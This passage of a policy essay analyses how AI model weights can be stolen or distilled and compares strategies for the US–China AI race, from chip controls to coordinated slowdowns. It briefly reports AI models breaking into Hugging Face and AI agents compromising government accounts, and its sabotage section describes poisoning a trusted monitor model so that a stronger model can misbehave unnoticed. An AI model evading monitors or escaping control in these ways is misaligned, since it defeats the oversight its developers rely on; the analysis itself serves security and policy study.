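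Nobody seems to have a good way of stopping distillation while still selling access to the model. The three agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, sharing findings across companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Altered answers could work well against a distiller that doesn't notice, though the agencies say Chinese companies already test for them. If a lab suspects the wrong customer, it also ends up giving bad answers to a legitimate user. Lawfare was unimpressed by the White House's plan, which relied heavily on sharing information. Uren (2026) is also pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Lambert thinks complete prevention is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would do much more.

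A lab could prevent it by not selling the model at all, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Ideas that arrive anyway

Sometimes a follower needs only to learn that something can be done. OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. It published little about how o1 worked, but several other labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI heard unofficially that Anthropic needed about two weeks. Similarly, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's version scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

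When OpenAI began selling a reasoning model, it revealed that such models worked, and no guard or firewall could have prevented that. Keeping the model private would have delayed imitators only until someone else had the same idea.

Chinese labs also do original research. DeepSeek found a way to shrink the record a model keeps of the text it has read, which makes long conversations much cheaper to run. It also devised GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's answers with one another instead of training a second model to judge them. American researchers have since used it widely. Kimi K3's unusual layers, which gave vLLM's developers so much work, are another sign of original research, since nobody can copy an architecture just by reading a model's answers. Interconnects lists the training stages of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5, which both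 included extensive reinforcement learning on several kinds of task.

These inventions don't show that China would have kept up without American work. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, which have much more computing power, invented the transformer and reasoning models. It expects such labs to keep finding more of the important ideas, because testing an idea takes a lot of computing power. Published research and gossip also help both sides. When DeepSeek publishes a good method, OpenAI can use it on far more chips.

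On the other hand, the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, like American labs, use most of their research computing for experiments and other work besides final training runs. They may be repeating some experiments that an American lab has already done, but they would have little reason to experiment if they were getting everything they needed from American labs.

### Hiring

A researcher who changes jobs can take years of experience along without copying any files. This is often legal, and much harder to detect than Linwei Ding's uploads from Google. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to recruit someone who knows all the secrets.

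However, pay mostly draws researchers to American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. For now, hiring probably helps American labs more than it hurts them, although losing one senior researcher to a Chinese lab could matter more than gaining a hundred junior ones.

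Requiring researchers to report relationships, ask permission to travel and live on site for security could make offers from abroad more attractive to them.

Nobody can say exactly how much of China's progress depended on American help. The evidence suggests that without distillation, Chinese labs would be perhaps five months further behind but still competent, with ideas of their own. Their shortage of chips would probably hold them back more than losing any one source of American know-how.

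### What guarded weights still buy

All of these slower routes leave the follower with work to do. Epoch AI estimates that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Raschka estimates that Chinese labs narrowed their lag behind the frontier by only about two months between the release of R1 in January 2025 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model could narrow it by more than that in a few weeks.

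Weight security can therefore stop rivals from catching up suddenly, but not gradually. That protection matters fairly little while American labs sell access to nearly every model they make and their lead is three months. It would matter much more if they started keeping their best models for their own research. Rivals could then no longer distill those models or learn from a product launch that a new idea had worked. The lead would grow, and a larger share of it would be in the weights, which a rival could steal.

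Automated research might also make secrets easier to keep, because AI systems on an isolated network could find and apply new methods that only a few people would need to understand. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with access to a whole codebase may reveal one team's secret work to another. Once research is automated, guarding secrets would also do little good if the weights were poorly protected, since a thief could use the stolen model to rediscover the methods used to build it.

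## What follows if the weights cannot be kept

In 2024 Aschenbrenner warned that if the United States neglected security for too long, it would be on the verge of superintelligence but years away from being able to protect it. It could then press on and in effect deliver superintelligence to the Chinese Communist Party, or wait for a crash security programme and risk losing its lead. He wanted the security work to start early enough to avoid this choice.

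Somebody may soon have to choose whether to wait for SL5. If AI research becomes automated at the start of 2027 and SL5 is ready in the middle of 2028, the wait would be 18 months, which is longer than the public lead of three to ten months.

Both options are a little better than he made them sound. Pressing on gives China the model only if a theft succeeds, which is likely over 18 months but not certain. Waiting might shorten the American lead by less than a month for each month of delay, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from if American labs stopped. But if the United States is six months ahead and stands still for 18, it keeps some of its lead only if China moves at less than a third of the previous American pace. That seems unlikely, because Chinese labs also have ideas of their own.

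People have proposed several ways out, and some of them need more from security than their supporters admit.

### Racing on chips and deployment

A strategist who has given up on protecting the weights can still favour a race if the United States can make better use of a model than a thief can. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes how democracies might get far ahead if their governments tighten controls on chips, disrupt distillation by Chinese labs and speed up the adoption of AI at home. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects these measures to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months in model intelligence.

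Chips have probably helped the United States stay ahead so far. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, partly because the United States has more computing power. But Chinese companies can get around the chip controls by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in data centres abroad. In July 2026 Anthropic called for stricter controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

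These measures would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. They could otherwise run it on rented servers in a third country, and the owner of the servers might never know. Stealing a better model would also make chip smuggling more profitable, because each chip could do more useful work.

Racing on chips depends less on security than the other courses do, but that dependence grows as the lead does. By the earlier arithmetic, a theft would shorten a 3-month lead by about a month and an 18-month lead by 16. A theft would therefore do the most damage to a lead like the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. None of the three measures for reaching that lead would stop a break-in.

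Deployment is harder to steal than a model, but it's not clear that the United States would win a race to deploy AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that one country could have the best model for difficult mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and phones. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, even Leavy (2026), who wants the United States to race, thinks China already leads in open-weight models. He notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

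Some people who fear AI also want to race, so that the most careful company reaches AGI first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises this idea in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). By his account, the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the good companies accelerate as fast as they can, build a very dangerous model well before anyone else, then work on making it safe and release it only when less careful companies are about to catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the openly nationalistic version of the race, since in both the good side speeds up to beat the bad side.

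The two have very different security needs. A company following plan C would build its most dangerous model early and then keep it for as long as possible, which gives spies the longest time to steal it. If they succeeded, they would have the model before anybody had finished making it safe. Insecure labs should probably find plan C the least attractive version of the race.

### Moving the work into a government project

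A government could bring vetting, legal powers and counterintelligence that companies lack, and it could make every American lab accept the same slowdown.

The US government could limit how many groups have AGI. Even if the leading lab guards its model perfectly, other labs in the United States and China may well build something similar within a year or two. Perfect security at one company would then delay the spread of AGI only that long, unless something stopped the other labs first. Only the government could stop the American ones, by absorbing them or forbidding them to go further.

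The main objection to a government project is that it may be too late to start one. It would need the same secure chips and shielded buildings that nobody has made yet, and a presidential order wouldn't speed up chip production. Moving thousands of people and several sets of weights from companies to government sites would also be dangerous, because both the old and new copies would need guarding while new staff arrived every week. The move would also show China exactly what the United States considered its most valuable secret.

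The sites might not be very safe to begin with. The Energy Department's national laboratories, which design America's nuclear weapons, would be natural hosts. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, notes that hackers got into laboratories belonging to the department in September 2024. They worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security. (This doesn't mean they reached anything classified, which the laboratories keep on separate networks.)

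A theft would also do more damage. The project would combine the best methods of all the leading labs, so a thief who got in could take all of the country's most advanced AI work.

### Holding back the automated researcher

A narrower proposal is to delay automated AI research until labs can withstand attacks by a state, while letting them continue their other business. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an automated researcher would erase the American lead at the worst possible moment and leave the labs no time to spend on safety. He thinks it makes no sense for the United States to let the labs advance frontier AI until they are secure.

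He gives a recent example of how insecure the labs are. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts, got into the company's internal code and left a harmless proposed change as proof. Code is easier to reach than weights, so this doesn't show that Hacktron could have taken a model. But a state could put far more people and time into the same target than a start-up can.

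The best thing about this proposal is that it would give labs an incentive to improve their security. Now, a lab that spends a month on security falls a month behind its American competitors. If the law allowed only secure labs to automate their research, the lab with the best security could start first, and competition would push all of them to become more secure.

The idea has some support in the industry, mostly for other reasons. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people holding the process back.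 He is mainly worried about losing control of the models.

One difficulty with forbidding the step Harjas wants to delay is deciding where it begins. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. If so, the labs have already taken part of that step, and whoever writes the rule would have to decide how much more is too much.

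Delaying automated research until the weights are secure could also let China catch up. Suppose that the United States is ten months ahead, that a theft would cut this to two, and that adequate security takes six months to build. If American labs wait and China doesn't, they begin automated research with a secure lead of four months. If they start immediately, their lead is ten months if the weights aren't stolen and two if they are. Waiting gives the longer lead on average only if the risk of theft is above 75%. If security takes three months, the risk has to be above about 38%. If it takes 18 months, the United States loses its lead before the security is ready.

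This calculation counts only months and leaves out the risk of an accident. A rival that stole an automated researcher might run it with fewer precautions than its owner would, and could cause an accident that hurts everyone. Somebody who takes that danger seriously would wait even if the risk of theft were much lower. Still, Harjas's advice works best for a country with a long lead and few repairs to make, and the United States seems to have a short lead and many repairs to make.

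### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a bid for dominance to provoke sabotage. Rivals might first spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. If those failed, they might bomb its data centres. Since every side can do this to the others, no side should expect its bid to succeed.

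They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the United States and China are already roughly in this position. They propose making it more stable by having states explain in advance what they would attack and why, and by building data centres far from cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* asks for a different kind of security from Aschenbrenner's. It aims to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue groups, whom nobody can deter, much as governments control the spread of nuclear material. Some spying between great powers helps, because China needs to see what American labs are doing to be confident that the United States isn't making a bid for dominance. A perfectly sealed American project would therefore alarm China.

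Among the critics are David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who asks what would have to change before MAIM met the conditions for deterrence, and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons. The comparison does seem weak in several places:

- Nuclear deterrence threatens a terrible response to an attack that everyone would notice. MAIM threatens a response to research, which people do indoors and which turns into a bid for dominance by degrees.
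- A state has to notice the bid in time. If automated research makes years of progress in a few months, a warning that takes a few months to confirm comes too late.
- Sabotage may not last. A lab can restore a spoiled model from a backup, and a country with many data centres can move the work.
- The saboteur has to believe that the victim won't hit back hard. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an act of war.

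A supporter could reply that deterrence doesn't have to be certain. A government might hesitate to spend a trillion dollars on a project that its rival has a fair chance of wrecking. This is reasonable, but deterrence works better against a slow, expensive project in a few known places than against a quick one.

Theft makes the arrangement harder to run. If China can copy an American model, it has less reason to sabotage the American project and may prefer to let it continue. The United States then has to watch for a Chinese project that can start from the stolen copy, needs no large training run and might be anywhere. Each additional state that steals a model adds another project to find.

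### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect rivals to attack, but they conclude that states should agree not to race. They argue that if the assumptions used to justify racing are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman say the race makes sense only if superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and know this. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence must arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual progress. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons isn't at the winner's mercy. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

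The first risk is war. If China believed that an American project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that the war would stay limited. On this argument, the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. Its rivals could fail to understand what is at stake, but advocates of racing assume that they do understand. The project could stay secret, which is probably impossible at that size. Or the rivals could believe they might still win, in which case the race is close and an American victory is far from certain.

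The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The sudden leap in capability makes the advantage decisive but also leaves people the least time to check the system, and a race shortens that time further.

The third is that whoever controls the system in the winning country would have enormous power at home too. Even if the United States won the race, it could lose its democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

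*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes part of this case, arguing that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Bauschard adds that a huge American lead, which Americans see as a safety margin, could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to AGI is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would most prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will. Promises are useless in a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

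Some made-up scores show how this works. Say that each country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, then:

- holding back is worth 3*q* on average
- racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*

Holding back is the better choice when *q* is above one half. If the country also comes to fear that it couldn't control what it built, and so values racing alone at only 1, the threshold falls to one third. Inspections help by raising *q*, and evidence that AI is hard to control helps by lowering the threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

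None of the three dangers requires theft to be likely. An AI can escape its owner's control, and a president can abuse it, even if nobody tries to steal it. The danger of war is greatest when theft is impossible, because China then has to attack, negotiate or accept defeat. If China can steal the American model, it can expect to stay in the race, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival with a chance of winning has less reason to attack.

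Racing carries risks whether or not American labs are secure. If they are insecure, a theft may remove most of their lead over China. Better security makes that less likely, but it also gives China more reason to attack if the lead keeps growing.

Supporters of racing have some good replies to Katzke and Futerman, whose argument applies only to people who expect a sudden and decisive leap in AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that wanting a general technological advantage over China is a different position. A government can want better drones and a stronger economy without expecting to disarm anyone. A Chinese government that doubted the leap would also have no reason to start a war over it.

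Their confidence in inspections also looks less justified now. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms control has worked in the past. In 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public, and much of their equipment can switch between serving customers and running experiments, so an inspector would struggle to tell weapons development from civilian work.

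### Slowing down together

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind about slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable models could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

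He proposes three steps. Each frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent they can verify compliance. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe.

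On China he is much closer to the supporters of racing. He thinks American companies should slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he writes, those projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are avoiding, and perhaps become able to "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, he wants to deny China chips, crack down on distillation and "strengthen security at the AI companies" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

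Amodei's plan depends heavily on that last item. If the slowdown can last only as long as the lead, a theft that cuts the lead to two months also cuts the slowdown to two months. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability. A public lead of three to ten months is too short for that even if nobody steals anything, so he needs the lead to grow, or China to slow down as well.

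China's reaction was discouraging. According to Stan, the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China eventually while trying to hold it back and widen the American lead. He has a point, because it's hard to ask a country to trust an agreement while cutting off its supply of chips. American negotiators might say, though, that the controls give China a reason to negotiate.

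Amodei also has critics on both sides in the US. Leavy thinks slowing down would be self-sabotage because it would hurt America's chance of reaching superintelligence first. Shultz objects that Amodei is provoking China, the country whose help he needs most, and offers no evidence that people there care less about controlling AI.

Lifland (2026), one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks the plan doesn't go nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown probably requires a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, American labs would resume,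 but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the US government tried to slow China down.

In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that by 7 December he was willing to support one as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a freeze would be good but doesn't expect it to happen.

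The United States and China took a small step in September, when they agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that the two countries use their talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to check on each other. A slowdown would probably be popular in the United States. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but also argues that a slowdown by one country alone wouldn't work.

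Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what he calls a Manchester Compact. His office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Protecting models from theft isn't one of the four headings, though an independent check could include a lab's defences against spies.

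### A model held back is still a file

Weak security undermines a pause as well as a race, because a rival can steal the model that a lab holds back.

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model more powerful than the best existing one, which belongs to an American lab. Inspectors would probably look for large training runs, which take months, many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. If China stole the American model, it would have the result of such a run without having to do one. It could use the model for a few secret jobs on only a few servers, which inspectors would be unlikely to find. A large research programme using the model would be much harder to hide, because experiments take so many chips. The agreement therefore wouldn't keep China from having the stolen model, but it would still limit what China could do with it.

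Fear of theft could also prevent countries from reaching an agreement. In the example with the made-up scores, a country holds back only if it thinks the other side probably will too. If either can cheat by copying a file, each has less reason to expect the other to hold back. Inspections create another problem because inspectors have to see enough to be sure nobody is cheating, and some of them may be spies.

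A pause makes weights easier to protect in one way, because a model that nobody uses doesn't have to be connected to anything. A lab could put the weights on a few encrypted drives in a vault, which is far simpler than protecting a model that answers millions of questions a day. But most people who want a pause want it for safety research on powerful models, and researchers would have to take the model out of the vault for that, at least part of the time.

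If a lab cannot secure its weights, a model it trains can be stolen even if the lab decides not to release it. Stopping before the training run avoids this risk because there are no new weights to steal. This favours proposals that limit training over ones that limit only release.

### Keeping out most thieves

Security short of SL5 could still stop thieves other than China, though it may be pointless in the race with China, because China would get through it.

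Suppose that two leading states each have a 20% chance of stealing a model in a given year, and ten weaker groups, such as criminal gangs and the intelligence services of smaller countries, each have a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve succeeds is about 78%. If the lab then improves its security enough to stop all ten weaker groups but does not hinder the two states, the chance of a theft falls to 36%.

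The remaining thieves are also less dangerous in some ways. A leading state has cities and an economy to lose, so other states can threaten it or bargain with it. Like the United States, it doesn't want terrorists to have the model, so it would probably try to guard its copy. Two governments with the same dangerous model might still reach an agreement, which would be impossible with twelve groups if some of them were unknown.

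This argument depends on the thief having good security. If China kept a stolen model on poorly protected servers, Russia or a criminal gang could steal it. If a Chinese company trained its own model on the stolen model's answers and published the weights, everyone would get much of the stolen model's ability. One theft by a careless state could therefore end the benefit of keeping the model from weaker groups.

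Partial security also gets harder to maintain as AI improves, because weak attackers gain the most from better AI. Lee describes an attack on the Taiwanese government in July 2026, in which a tool built from two free software packages ran up to eight AI agents for four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems and broke into at least 85 accounts. Labs will therefore have to keep improving their defences to keep criminals out. That is still a much more achievable goal for 2027 than SL5, and it is worth achieving whichever way the race with China goes.

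### Breaking what nobody can steal

Even if a lab makes its weights impossible to steal, a rival may still be able to damage the model, and not every protection against theft also protects against sabotage. A slow cable keeps terabytes of weights from leaving, but training requires bringing in enormous amounts of material, and a saboteur might need to change only a tiny part of it.

A saboteur could make the model worse at its job or, more alarmingly, make it dangerous. Labs often use a weaker, trusted AI to watch a stronger, untrusted one. If a saboteur slipped examples into the weaker model's training data that taught it to ignore a certain signal, the stronger one could misbehave without anyone noticing. A lab that trusted its strong model completely might be even more exposed, because it would have fewer checks if someone corrupted that model. Cruder methods would work too, such as cutting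 the power or damaging the cooling.

Sabotage can shrink a short lead more than theft does. If the United States is three months ahead, a theft that leaves China two months behind reduces the lead by one month, while sabotage that delays the American lab by two months reduces it by two. China could take the lead by doing both. If it stole the model, got it running while two months behind, and then put the American lab out of action for three months, it would end up one month ahead.

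A state would probably rather steal a model than sabotage it, since theft gives the state something useful. But sabotage becomes more attractive as theft gets harder, so a lab that protects only its weights may just lead attackers to switch. The SL5 Task Force's draft covers sabotage as well for this reason, and anyone who expects security to preserve a lead has to include defenses against sabotage when estimating the work required.

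### The five courses compared

| Course | What it assumes | What a theft does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Race on chips and deployment | Export controls work, and using AI widely matters more than having the only copy of the best model | Removes most of a long lead in capability. The thief can do small, dangerous jobs at once but lacks the chips to use the model as widely. |
| Government project | The state can protect a model much better than companies can, and starts early enough | Could give the thief the best work of every American lab at once. |
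| Hold back automated research | The lead is longer than the wait, or China waits too | Does limited damage during the wait, if labs haven't trained the automated researcher. Afterwards it wastes the wait. |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each side can see a rival's bid for dominance and stop it in time | Creates another project to find and watch. A theft by terrorists puts the model with people nobody can deter. |
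| Slow down together | Both sides prefer restraint and can check on each other | Lets a cheat skip the training run that inspectors look for. If only the leader slows down, it also uses up the lead that pays for the slowdown. |
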